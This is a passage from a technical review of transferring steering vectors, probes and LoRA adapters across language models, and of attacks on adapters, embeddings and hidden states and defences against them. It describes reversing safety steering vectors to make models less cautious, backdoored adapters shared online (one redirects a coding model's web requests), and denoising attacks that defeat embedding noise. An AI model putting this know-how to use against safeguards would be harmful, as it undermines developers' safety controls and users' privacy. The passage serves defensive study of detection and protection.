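| Rotation, after rescaling each model's axes separately | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation achieves 0.72, which is 92% of the unconstrained linear map's 0.78. Most of the gap comes from differences in scale along particular axes.

The 92% compares two transferred vectors, so it doesn't measure how close either comes to the target model's own vector. Between language models, the rotated vector raised the probability of the intended word as much as the target's own vector did. The gap was large between language models and image classifiers trained without any text, where a rotated vector had 84% to 85% of the effect of one transferred with the best linear map, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the target's own vector.

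Murphy and Brostow offer a partial explanation of why a rotation works so well. These models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it. A developer could rotate all the hidden states and adjust the neighbouring weights so that the model behaves the same. The developer generally could not do this after stretching the space along one axis, because the rescaling would no longer give equivalent results. Each model's angles are therefore a property of the model rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that both models learn the same relations between concepts from the world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, but they did not test this.

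### Truthfulness and sentiment

Single words are a favourable case for transfer, because both models can output "dog" and the direction is meant to make that word more likely. A defender is more likely to want a direction for a concept such as truthfulness, which has no single output word.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the concepts of truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", which marks questions the model could not answer correctly in six attempts. Their steering vector is the difference between a model's average hidden states for texts with and without the concept. Their probe starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot.

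Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. The best truthfulness probes steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers. In Gemma, that difference barely separated true answers from false ones when used as a probe (AUROC 0.60), yet adding it to hidden states made the model favour true answers.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia to move both kinds of direction between the three models. They compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed the target model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no vector could do better just by having a larger overall effect. The table gives the range over the six combinations of source and target.

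| Concept | Performance kept by transferred probes | Effect kept by transferred steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| Unknown | 89–96% | 30–79% |

Both columns compare a transferred direction with the target model's own. For probes, the figure is the share of the target's own AUROC above 0.5 (chance) that the transferred probe keeps. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 85% has an AUROC of about 0.89.

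For truthfulness and sentiment, probes kept a larger share than steering vectors in 11 of 12 cases, but this count makes the gap look more certain than it is. The probes were scored by AUROC, which can't exceed 1, and near that limit a large loss of separation between the classes lowers it only slightly. On a scale without this limit, the same probes kept 65% to 79% and were ahead in 9 of 12 cases. The cases also overlap, because they all come from three models. Sadeghi and Becker had set thresholds in advance for strong and weak sharing, and 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive under them.

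Some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's hidden states on new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

### Why other results are weaker

A small solo project found only weak steering transfer between model families at 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its scale calls for caution, but there is other evidence against easy transfer. Oozeer and colleagues had mixed results with simple maps, and *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* argues that success depends on the architecture. Lee and colleagues found that token vectors had little in common even between Gemma 2 models of different sizes.

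Small size probably doesn't explain the weak results by itself, because Murphy and Brostow's directions transferred well even among models of about a billion parameters. Differences in architecture don't necessarily prevent transfer either, at least for simpler tasks. In video classifiers, Murphy and Brostow found that a convolutional network was at least as similar in J-space to transformers as the transformers were to each other, and a single rotation moved directions both ways. But these classifiers had all learned the same list of human actions, so they may have more in common than two language models from different developers.

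How well transfer works depends on the texts used to fit the map. Huang and colleagues' transfers weakened when the map came from texts about another concept, and Sadeghi and Becker's neutral maps were less accurate on the relevant texts. Even with the same two models, a study will tend to report stronger transfer if it fits its map on the concept's own texts than if it uses few or unrelated texts.

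The results of a transfer also depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of the model's own truthfulness vector fell from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28, on a scale that measures how far the model comes to prefer the true answer. A transferred vector tested at layer 28 would appear to fail even if it worked as well as the model's own. Maps fitted to token vectors, like those of Lee and colleagues, also work poorly in early layers. Murphy and Brostow found that matching only token vectors gave a side-effect correlation of 0.44 to 0.48 about a quarter of the way through the model, compared with 0.85 to 0.86 for J-space directions. This may explain why Gemma 2 looks unpromising in Lee and colleagues' comparison, even though Bello and colleagues moved vectors between two Gemma 2 models with a map fitted on hidden states.

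Finally, studies can disagree because they measure different things. Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment vectors from two sources into Gemma. The transferred vectors had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, but their cosine similarities to it were −0.17 and −0.02, which alone would suggest that the transfer had failed completely. Gemma's vector has a large component that doesn't affect sentiment, and the transferred vectors lacked it.

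These differences could account for much of the conflict. No published study has tested this by moving the same vectors between the same models with each kind of map, at several layers, and scoring the results with each method, so the solo project's weak results can't yet be dismissed as a product of its methods. The better-supported view is that word directions transfer well between language models, probes for broad concepts transfer fairly well, and steering vectors for such concepts lose part of their effect. The size of that loss varies and is sometimes large.

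### Reusing detectors and interventions

Moving steering vectors and probes between models would save defenders from repeating expensive work for every new one. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) took thousands of features from Gemma 2 2B that already had plain-language descriptions, such as "chess-related terminology". They used a Procrustes map to find the matching parts of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. In Llama, the parts that best matched the chess feature responded most strongly to commentary on chess games. Puri and colleagues could also steer Llama toward a concept without collecting examples of it. They estimate that the method makes a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper to interpret.

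Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied steering-vector transfer to models that operate software tools. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still issue the command that carries it out. Bonás and colleagues searched a model's hidden states just before the answer for a direction associated with unsafe commands, then moved it to a larger model of the same family with a map fitted only on harmless requests. The largest step was from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B. They report that safety interventions transferred, but they had to choose the layer and strength separately for each larger model.

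A transferred detector also needs its alarm threshold adjusted. The constant in the probe rule shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking of texts or the AUROC. But it can change how many texts exceed a fixed threshold, and so can errors in the map. A company that reuses a detector would need examples from the new model to set the threshold, though perhaps far fewer than it would need to train a new detector.

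A map between two models transfers harmful directions as easily as protective ones, because the fitting procedure does not depend on what a direction does. Many safety directions also have the opposite effect when their sign is reversed, so a vector that makes a model more cautious can also be used to make it less cautious. Publishing a good map therefore makes every direction known for one model potentially useful on the other.

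Steering, however, requires write access, which is the ability to change the target model's hidden states while it runs. Ordinary customers of a hosted model lack this access. Someone who runs an open-weight model has it, but can usually compute the direction in that model directly and get better results than a transfer would give. Transfer would save this attacker effort and examples, but would not give access to anything new. Intruders and dishonest agents are a more serious concern because they may be able to insert vectors without having the whole model to study.

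Using a transferred probe requires only read access to a model's hidden states. A thief who has hidden states from a private model, and knows the texts behind some of them, could use those pairs to fit a map between that model and a public one. The thief could then use a probe trained on the public model to look for a property in the remaining states, without running the private model. For this purpose, the high scores of transferred probes are more worrying than the mixed results for steering. But Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 texts with hidden states from both models, and they did not test how well probes transfer when only a few hundred pairs have leaked.

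## What a leaked or shared adapter reveals and carries

An adapter reads hidden states and writes changes back to them, so one file acts as both a probe and a steering vector. Someone who obtains the file may want to know what data it was trained on, while someone who can't may try to copy what it does. Either may also want to use it on a different base model. Success at one of these is weak evidence that the others will work, since an adapter can contain a customer's secret and still be useless on any model but its own.

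### Recognising the training data

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tested whether an adapter reveals the kind of data it was trained on. Rane trained 36 adapters for one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 public datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and narrative prose. A classifier then had to identify an adapter's domain without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset. Its input was a summary of the adapter's weights, of the adapted model's hidden states on 200 neutral prompts, or of the model's replies to those prompts. In a separate test, the classifier had to identify the exact dataset after seeing another adapter trained on it.

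| What the classifier used | Right domain, unseen dataset | Right dataset out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 42% | 100% |
| Hidden states | 61% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% | 94% |
| Chance | 20% | 6% |

The 42% for weights may be due to chance. Two adapters came from each dataset, so the 36 results aren't independent, and a 95% interval that allows for this runs from 19% to 64%. Rane had predicted that weights would reveal the most. That prediction probably failed because the summary recorded the size of the weight changes but not their directions. Rane cites earlier work that predicted attributes of the training data from the LoRA matrices themselves, so a better summary might reveal more.

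A leaked adapter is still a risk despite the weak result for weights, because anyone with the file and its public base model can run the two together and collect hidden states and outputs. A customer who can only chat with the adapted model can also collect outputs, which gave the best result even without token probabilities.

The near-perfect scores for exact datasets barely changed when Rane trained a third adapter per dataset on a fresh sample of its records. An auditor who suspects a developer of using a particular dataset could therefore train adapters on it and compare them with the developer's. The auditor would need a copy of the suspected data and probably a similar training recipe, because when Rane changed the adapter rank to 64, the weight-based classifier labelled all five adapters as medical.

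Membership inference is a narrower attack that tests whether one specific record was in the training data. The attacker computes a score for the record and infers that it was included if the score exceeds a threshold. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assembles fifteen such attacks against LoRA models and refines several by using the original model as a reference. This helps because a common phrase is easy to predict with or without the adapter, while a record that becomes much easier to predict with the adapter was probably in its training data. Rane notes that membership inference on large language models is often barely better than chance. Even when it works, it only confirms that a record the attacker already has was in the training data.

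### What capacity can rule out

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 options. Such a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 704, and only memorisation can make a random sequence easier to predict. If the trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), the memorised amount is

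m(x) = 704 + log₂ p(x), or 0 if this is negative

For example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 still needs 2 bits per token, or 128 in all, so it has memorised 576 bits of the sequence.

The total amount of information an adapter stores levels off once the training data exceed what it can hold. On a model with 2.2 million weights, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, compared with 3.95 when Tan and colleagues trained the whole model. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight. Adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of equal size on attention layers.

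An adapter can't leak more information than it can store. At 3.4 bits each, 100,000 trained numbers hold about 42 kilobytes, but many shared adapters are much larger. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trained numbers. If the same rates apply at that size, which Tan and colleagues did not test, it could hold 10 to 17 megabytes. That is more than a dozen novels as plain text, and larger than many fine-tuning datasets.

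Even an adapter with a small capacity can hold a secret. A random nine-digit identification number carries about 30 bits, so 15 trained parameters could store it. Capacity is also measured on adapters trained to memorise as much as possible, so it doesn't show how much of any particular record an ordinary adapter has memorised.

Two adapters with the same capacity can leak very different amounts of their training data, depending on how they were trained. To study ordinary training, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the data for a task and trained the same adapter with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and learns from their scores. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, because the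 model rarely or never guessed a secret and so was never rewarded for one.

An adapter can store part of the information in a secret without letting an attacker extract the full text. A random eight-digit number carries about 27 bits, so if the adapter stores 60% of them, about 11 remain unknown on average. The attacker's task is then like choosing among 1,600 candidates instead of 100 million, which is a serious loss of secrecy but not a full disclosure. The attacker would also need to know enough of the surrounding record to ask for the secret.

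### Copying an adapter without the file

A thief who has the adapter file already has the adapter's function, so copying that function matters when the owner keeps the file private but reveals some of what the adapter computes. In *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a company trains a private adapter for a public model, RoBERTa-large, on a customer's data. Cryptographic protocols can hide the data from the company during training, but three existing protocols reveal intermediate results to the customer. These are either hidden states or logits (the scores for each possible label) for the customer's own examples.

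Xie and colleagues showed that a customer can train a second adapter to reproduce those results. With hidden states from a single training step on 32 examples, the copy gave the same label as the original on 99.2% of test inputs in a sentiment task. With logits instead, the two agreed on about 94%.

The 94% figure overstates the leak, because a model that the customer trained without seeing any intermediate results already agreed with the company's adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs in three of the four tasks. The leak is clearer on the hardest task, where copies agreed on 83% to 93% of inputs and the customer's own model on at most 72%. Logits also revealed little or nothing unless the customer submitted extra public sentences. Hidden states reveal more, presumably because each one contains many numbers instead of one per label.

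All four tasks had only a few possible labels, so high agreement doesn't mean that the two adapters have similar weights. It also doesn't show that the method could copy an adapter that writes long answers.

The effect of fine-tuning may be easy to copy because part of it is close to linear. *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer* (O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia, 2025) fitted one matrix to map a base model's hidden states to those of its fine-tuned version, then applied the fine-tuned version's classifier to the mapped states. When sorting banking enquiries into 77 categories, this method was 83% accurate, compared with 92% for the fine-tuned model and 64% for a simple classifier on the base model's states. It recovered much less of the gain from fine-tuning when classifying emotions in short messages, where the corresponding accuracies were 66%, 91% and 59%. Each pair of models shared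 a base, so these results do not show transfer between unrelated models, despite the paper's title.

### Why an adapter depends on its base model

The simplest adapter has rank 1. Its matrix A is a single row a, its matrix B is a single column b, and the correction it adds is

BAx = b (a · x)

Multiplying the row a by the input gives a single number, and b determines how that number changes the output. If a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the adapter doubles the first entry of the input and adds the result to the second entry of the output. For the input (3, 5), the correction is (0, 6).

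Suppose a second base model does the same computation with the two entries swapped throughout. Its input is (5, 3), and the correction should be (6, 0). The original adapter gives (0, 10) because it reads from and writes to the wrong entries. An adapter that works for this model is a = (0, 1) and b = (2, 0).

More generally, if the second model's inputs are Px and its outputs are Qy, where P and Q are invertible matrices, the adapter must become

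B′ = QB and A′ = AP⁻¹

B therefore follows the rule for steering vectors, and A follows the rule for probes. A thief who moves an adapter to another model needs both maps for every matrix the adapter changes. Real models also differ in the number and size of their layers.

*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) proposes making adapters portable between models by giving them a model's attention patterns as input instead of its hidden states. The paper finds that these patterns are similar across models. This could help developers who want portable adapters, but it doesn't make an ordinary leaked adapter portable.

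### Moving between related base models

A model derived from another keeps much of the original's coordinate system. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes protective adapters trained on the original versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and then attached, unchanged, to the instruction-tuned versions. They worked about as well as adapters trained directly on the instruction-tuned versions, but were less resistant to attacks spread over several turns.

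In *GRAFT*, Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved adapters from the language model Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-VL, which is built on it and also accepts images. They ran the same texts through both models and used ridge regression to fit a map from the new model's inputs back to the old one's. They applied this map to the adapter's input matrix, A, and left its output matrix, B, unchanged. After further training on ten text tasks, the moved adapters averaged 83.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch.

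Most of that small gain didn't depend on the map. In the only one of the four task orders with this comparison, adapters copied without a map reached 83.0% and mapped ones reached 83.7%. Every adapter was trained further on the new task, so the experiment shows that an old adapter is a useful starting point, but not that it kept its function when transferred.

LoRA-X moves adapters with no further training, but only adapters built for the purpose. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LORA-X*, begin by splitting each weight matrix of the original model into UΣVᵀ, as the Procrustes method does with XᵀY. Here the columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ gives the strength of each pair. An ordinary adapter can use any directions. LoRA-X keeps the 320 strongest pairs from the base model and trains only changes to their strengths. To move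 the resulting correction ΔW to a target model, Farhadzadeh and colleagues project it onto the directions in the target's own weights:

ΔW_target = U_t U_tᵀ ΔW V_t V_tᵀ

The projection discards whatever falls outside the target's directions. It doesn't rotate or relabel anything, so when the layers have the same size, it depends on the two models already sharing coordinates.

Farhadzadeh and colleagues tested adapters for artistic styles on Stable Diffusion image generators. In eight combinations of style and target model, the moved adapter scored between 5% lower and 4% higher on image quality than an adapter trained on the target. Its images were less varied in six of the eight, by up to 13%. They report no score for images made without an adapter, so it is unclear how much the adapters contributed to the quality. Every target in this comparison belonged to the same family as its source.

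Ordinary adapters did worse. A rank-32 LoRA projected the same way had a quality score of 0.247, compared with 0.315 for one trained on the target model. The estimated difficulty of a transfer, calculated from the base models' weights, was also higher between model families than within them.

### Moving between unrelated base models

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) attempts the harder case of transferring ordinary adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The method extracts the 320 strongest directions from each weight matrix in both models, fits a least-squares map from the source's directions to the target's, and projects the adapter into the aligned space. It needs no training data and takes less than 20 minutes.

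An exact fit here is not evidence that the models are similar, just as it isn't for steering-vector maps fitted on too few texts. The source model's directions are all at right angles to each other, so some matrix always maps them exactly onto the target model's. The map pairs the two models' directions in order of strength, whether or not the paired directions represent the same thing. The published formula for the final projection also multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes when the two models' layers differ in size, so the exact procedure is unclear.

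The argument therefore depends on the results. Xia and colleagues tested four target models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows the two largest gains from each kind of adapter. For moved adapters, both were on difficult science questions, and for natively trained adapters, both were on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Target and test | No adapter | Trained on the target | Moved from another model |
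|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, science | 71.4% | 73.6% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, science | 68.4% | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HellaSwag | 56.6% | 60.9% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, HellaSwag | 49.8% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

Across the 16 combinations, native adapters raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points and moved adapters by 0.5. Xia and colleagues conclude that moved adapters perform comparably to native ones, but the native adapters helped so little that an adapter with no effect would also have scored close to them. The two science results account for nearly four fifths of the moved adapters' total gain, and the other 14 results average a gain of about 0.1 points. On HellaSwag, where native training helped Llama most, the moved adapter gave almost no improvement.

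Cross-LoRA's alignment step made almost no difference on easier science questions. Llama scored 83.3% with Cross-LoRA, 83.2% with the adapter's matrices simply resized, and 82.6% with no adapter. Alignment did help on the difficult questions (70.7% against 68.2%). Overall, the evidence that an ordinary adapter can be moved between unrelated language models without retraining is weak.

None of these experiments moved a harmful adapter between unrelated base models. Xia and colleagues tested only benign question answering, and the other transfers stayed within a family. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on fine-tuning, lists spread across model families as a possible aim of attackers. The survey's own experiments instead tested whether a backdoor planted in one language also works in another, and this failed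 completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

An attacker may have little use for such a transfer, because training a separate harmful adapter for each popular base model takes little compute. Behaviour can also pass between unrelated models through text. Xia and colleagues describe an earlier method, Trans-LoRA, that uses the adapted source model to generate examples and trains a new adapter on them. This takes about as long as the original training, but it doesn't require the two models to have similar representations.

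### Finding backdoored adapters

A more immediate danger is an adapter that already contains a backdoor for the model it was made for. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish one on a sharing site and wait for downloads, without controlling anyone's training. A buyer or the site's operator can look for backdoors by inspecting the weights, which doesn't require running the adapter, or by examining the adapted model's behavior.

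In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) summarised each adapter in 20 numbers that describe how large its changes to one attention layer are and how concentrated they are in a few directions. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, so its changes should be concentrated in fewer directions than those of a broad skill. They trained a separate detector for each of three model families on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in a new set.

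This result is strong, but the test conditions were favourable. The test adapters had the same rank and the same kinds of trigger as the training ones, and no attacker had tried to evade the detector. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. On a site with hundreds of thousands of adapters, even a 1% rate would wrongly flag thousands of files.

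*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that weight statistics can become unreliable for detecting backdoors when the model size or adapter rank changes. One statistic perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 (0.5 is chance) on the 7-billion version. There, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. A threshold set for rank 16 also missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

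Lelle's other detector measured how the adapted model's answers changed when various phrases preceded a prompt. The same threshold also worked on the larger model and on a Llama model. On the original model, the detector was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83% to 87% of backdoors with no false alarms. But with a very different trigger, one of its two measures failed completely.

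In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a one-page summary of each adapter and a description of its intended behavior. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address.

| What the summary described | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the weights | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
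| Changes in the outputs | 41 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The output summary came from running the original and the adapted model on six ordinary tasks and listing the words that the adapter made much more likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but the backdoor was still visible because it slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even in normal use.

The zero for weights is due as much to the summary as to the adapters. One of the summary's two tables was empty because it covered a part of the model that these adapters didn't change. When Bulut fine-tuned all the layers instead, the same reviewer found 40 of 47 backdoors from the weights and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. The reviewer also had no labelled backdoors to learn from, unlike the detectors that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained. A detector calibrated for the same base model and rank can therefore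 find a backdoor from the weights. Lelle's and Bulut's results support also running an unfamiliar adapter in isolation and checking its outputs.

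## Protecting embeddings, internal states and adapters

Checking an unfamiliar adapter protects the person who loads it. A company that holds its own embeddings, hidden states or private adapters must keep using them, often on a cloud provider's machines, without revealing the text behind them. Replacing the vectors with random numbers would hide the text but make them useless, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text from the original vectors. A protection should therefore be judged equally on what it hides and on how useful it leaves the vectors. The choice of protection also depends on the attacker, because a thief with a copied disk, a provider that runs the search and a customer who can submit texts have very different capabilities.

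### Added noise

The simplest defence releases a blurred embedding y in place of the true embedding z:

y = z + ε

Each entry of the noise vector ε is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Morris and colleagues reported in 2023 that noise with σ = 0.01 severely damaged Vec2Text's reconstructions but barely affected search. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work commonly used the same value.

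Noise can disrupt inversion with little effect on search because search uses only part of the information in an embedding. If an embedding has length 1 and 768 entries, adding noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.01 to each entry gives a noise vector with a length of about σ√768, or 0.28. A search takes the dot product of the embedding with a query vector, so only the part of the noise that lies along the query affects the result. That part has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a document with a similarity of 0.80 will almost never rank below one with 0.70. An inversion model uses all 768 entries, so all of the noise affects its input.

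Noise also makes it harder for Vec2Text to correct its guesses, because it compares the stolen vector with the embedding of each guess. If the service adds noise to both, their difference contains noise of length 0.39. As the guesses improve, this noise obscures the small errors that remain.

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that the protection is much weaker against an attacker who prepares for it. Their attacker can submit texts to the protected service but receives only noisy vectors. The team trained one network to remove some of the noise and a version of Vec2Text to work on the cleaned vectors. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 on texts cut to 32 tokens.

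| Embeddings and attack | GTR, BLEU | GTR, token F1 | GTE, BLEU | GTE, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, ordinary Vec2Text | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| Noise, Vec2Text trained without noise | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Noise, Vec2Text trained with noise | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| Noise, with noise removal | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |

The 2023 claim roughly describes the second row, and the last row shows how much of the protection depended on the attacker not adapting. With noise removal, the attack reached 83% to 89% of its token F1 on clean embeddings. On unfamiliar text, token F1 was 77 for medical exam questions (85 without noise) and 33 for news articles (43 without noise).

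Removing even a little of the noise helped the attack considerably. For GTR, a first version of the network raised the average cosine similarity between noisy and clean vectors only from 0.918 to 0.932, yet BLEU rose from 19 to 36. When Wang and colleagues doubled the noise level σ to 0.02 without retraining the attack, token F1 on GTR fell only from 77 to 72. A defender could add still more noise, but large enough noise also makes search less accurate.

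This attacker can query the protected service and train on up to seven million texts. The results don't cover a thief who has only the noisy vectors, and Wang and colleagues did not report how often the attack recovered names or whole texts exactly. Noise may still be worth adding against weaker attackers, since it has so little downside, but it doesn't justify giving the vectors to someone who shouldn't see the text.

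Ordinary noise is equally likely to move an embedding in any direction. *TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to choose the direction for each embedding. Training rewards changed embeddings that stay close to the original vector and to the centre of a chosen cluster, and that are classified as free of personal information. The user sets the size of the change.

Tang and colleagues tested a change of length 2.5, about nine times the length of the noise above. Without protection, Vec2Text recovered 32% to 84% of texts exactly, depending on the dataset, and with TextCrafter it recovered almost none. The cost was considerable:

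| Protection | Accuracy of classifiers that use the embeddings, across four datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 86–98.5% |
| TextCrafter | 74.5–79% |
| Ordinary noise of similar total length | 63–73% |
| Noise set to meet a differential privacy guarantee | 52.5–63% |

Differential privacy sets a formal limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. It is the only protection in the table with such a guarantee, but it also reduced usefulness the most.

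Choosing the direction of the noise therefore helps, though accuracy overstates the remaining performance. With TextCrafter, accuracy on texts about drug side effects was 75%, but macro-F1, which gives rare and common classes equal weight, fell from 97 to 51. The classifier may mostly have been guessing the more common class. The privacy tests used standard Vec2Text and assumed that the attacker can't use the network that chooses the noise. Given Wang and colleagues' results, the protection may not hold against an attacker who trains on protected vectors.

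### Secret rotations

A secret rotation costs search nothing, because it leaves every distance unchanged. Suppose a company turns all its vectors by 90 degrees before storing them:

| Text | Original vector | Stored vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |
| C | (1, 4) | (−4, 1) |

In both columns, A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 4 apart, and B and C are 5 apart. The same holds for any number of entries. If U is a rotation, with reflection allowed, then UᵀU is the identity matrix, and

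|Ux − Uy|² = (x − y)ᵀUᵀU(x − y) = |x − y|²

A company that rotates its stored embeddings can apply the same rotation to each query vector and get the same results as without the rotation. A thief who feeds the stored vectors to an inversion model built for the original encoder gets nonsense.

But the thief still has the shape of the rotated vectors, and could try to solve for the rotation by matching them against a similar set of vectors, as in unpaired translation. If the encoder is private, this attack depends on encoders sharing a shape, so that a public encoder can supply the matching set. Dar's translator worked between encoders whose shapes agreed only approximately, whereas a rotated copy of a public encoder has exactly the same shape as the original. The thief would still need reference texts similar enough to the hidden ones.

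Rotations can protect a model's hidden states as well. In split inference, the server can look up the first vectors it receives in the model's public table of token vectors. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, let the server run the model without seeing the vectors in their original coordinates. The user multiplies each vector x by a secret rotation U and uploads a disguised copy of each weight matrix W, with a second secret rotation O:

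(OWUᵀ)(Ux) = O(Wx)

The server computes the right answer in rotated coordinates and sends back the final vectors. The user reverses the rotation and works out the next token locally, so the server doesn't receive the answer as text.

Ordinary transformers don't quite allow this, because they multiply each entry of a hidden state by its own learned factor, which ties the model to particular coordinates. Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced these factors with a single number per step. In four models trained from scratch, the largest of them Llama 3.2 1B, this raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 0.1% to 2%. After fine-tuning on medical abstracts, perplexity was between 1% lower and 0.4% higher than for ordinary versions.

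An attacker's ten best guesses included the right token more than 35% of the time without the rotation and at most 1.3% of the time with it. The lower figure held even for attacks that tried to work out the rotation by comparing the uploaded weights with the public ones.

That result depends on fine-tuning as well as the rotation. The rotation preserves the length of each vector, and tokens in the public table have distinctive lengths, so an attacker could recover nearly every token if the table were unmodified. The user therefore has to fine-tune the model, including the table, and keep the new table private. Yukhimchuk and colleagues trained with large steps to move the weights well away from the public version, so a user who fine-tunes only lightly would be less safe.

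Yukhimchuk and colleagues say that an attacker could still, in principle, recover the text by finding the coordinates that the rotation hides. The server still sees lengths, distances, repeated tokens and the scores that attention computes. They warn that reusing a key, or letting the server learn some of the prompts, may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tested. If a key leaks, every session it protected is exposed. The method also requires an open-weight model, and a provider can't serve users with different keys from one shared copy of the weights.

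### Learned transforms and keys

A developer can also train a network to disguise vectors. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (Roopa and Roopa, 2026) describes a version of this without a secret key. A small network on the user's machine shifts the vector of each token in the prompt, and the provider feeds the shifted vectors to an unmodified Qwen model with 27 billion weights.

The model's accuracy on 1,490 multiple-choice questions fell only from 82.3% to 80.7%. However, 68 right answers became wrong and 45 wrong ones became right, mostly on questions where the model had only slightly favored its original answer. The provider can read the reply, so the method can't protect any fact that the reply repeats.

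An attacker who could run the disguising network on chosen texts recovered all 2,794 tokens in 96 short prompts. A simple check had made the disguise look moderately effective, because 59.7% of the tokens no longer had their own entry as the closest match in the public table. Keeping the network private would not have helped, since the attack also succeeded in all 42 tests where the attacker had only a different network trained the same way. Roopa and Roopa attribute the failure to the design, which leaves most of each original vector unchanged.

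A fixed rotation would score perfectly on a simple test of protection, even though it preserves every relationship between the vectors. A high score on such a test therefore proves only that a particular attack failed, although a low score does prove exposure.

Roopa and Roopa compare their network with OSNIP, a similar method in which a secret key also determines the shift. They report that in tests by OSNIP's developers, attacks always succeeded when the method used no key or the attacker had the right key, and never succeeded when the attacker had a wrong key. The owner must therefore guard the key as carefully as a password. The failure of attacks with a wrong key is weaker evidence of security than exists for standard encryption, where cryptographers have studied the problem of finding the right key for decades. An attacker might be able to estimate OSNIP's transformation from protected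 vectors without the key.

### Geometric access control

Some systems use secret transformations to stop users of a shared vector database from accessing each other's documents. Each group of documents has its own access policy and its own transformation. A trusted server applies the transformation for the user's policy to each query, so the query lands near documents the user is allowed to read and far from the rest. The company that hosts the database never sees the keys.

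Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, published in November 2026, analysed several such systems. In a simplified version, the server rotates an embedding e and attaches an anchor, a vector of length M that is the same for all documents under one policy. The anchors of different policies are at right angles. If all the embeddings have length 1, the cosine similarity between a query q and a document e is

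(q · e + M²) / (1 + M²) under the same policy

and at most

1 / (1 + M²) under different policies

The dot product q · e lies between −1 and 1, so every permitted document ranks above every forbidden one if M² − 1 > 1, or M² > 2. With M² = 3, permitted documents score at least 0.5 and forbidden ones at most 0.25, whatever they are about.

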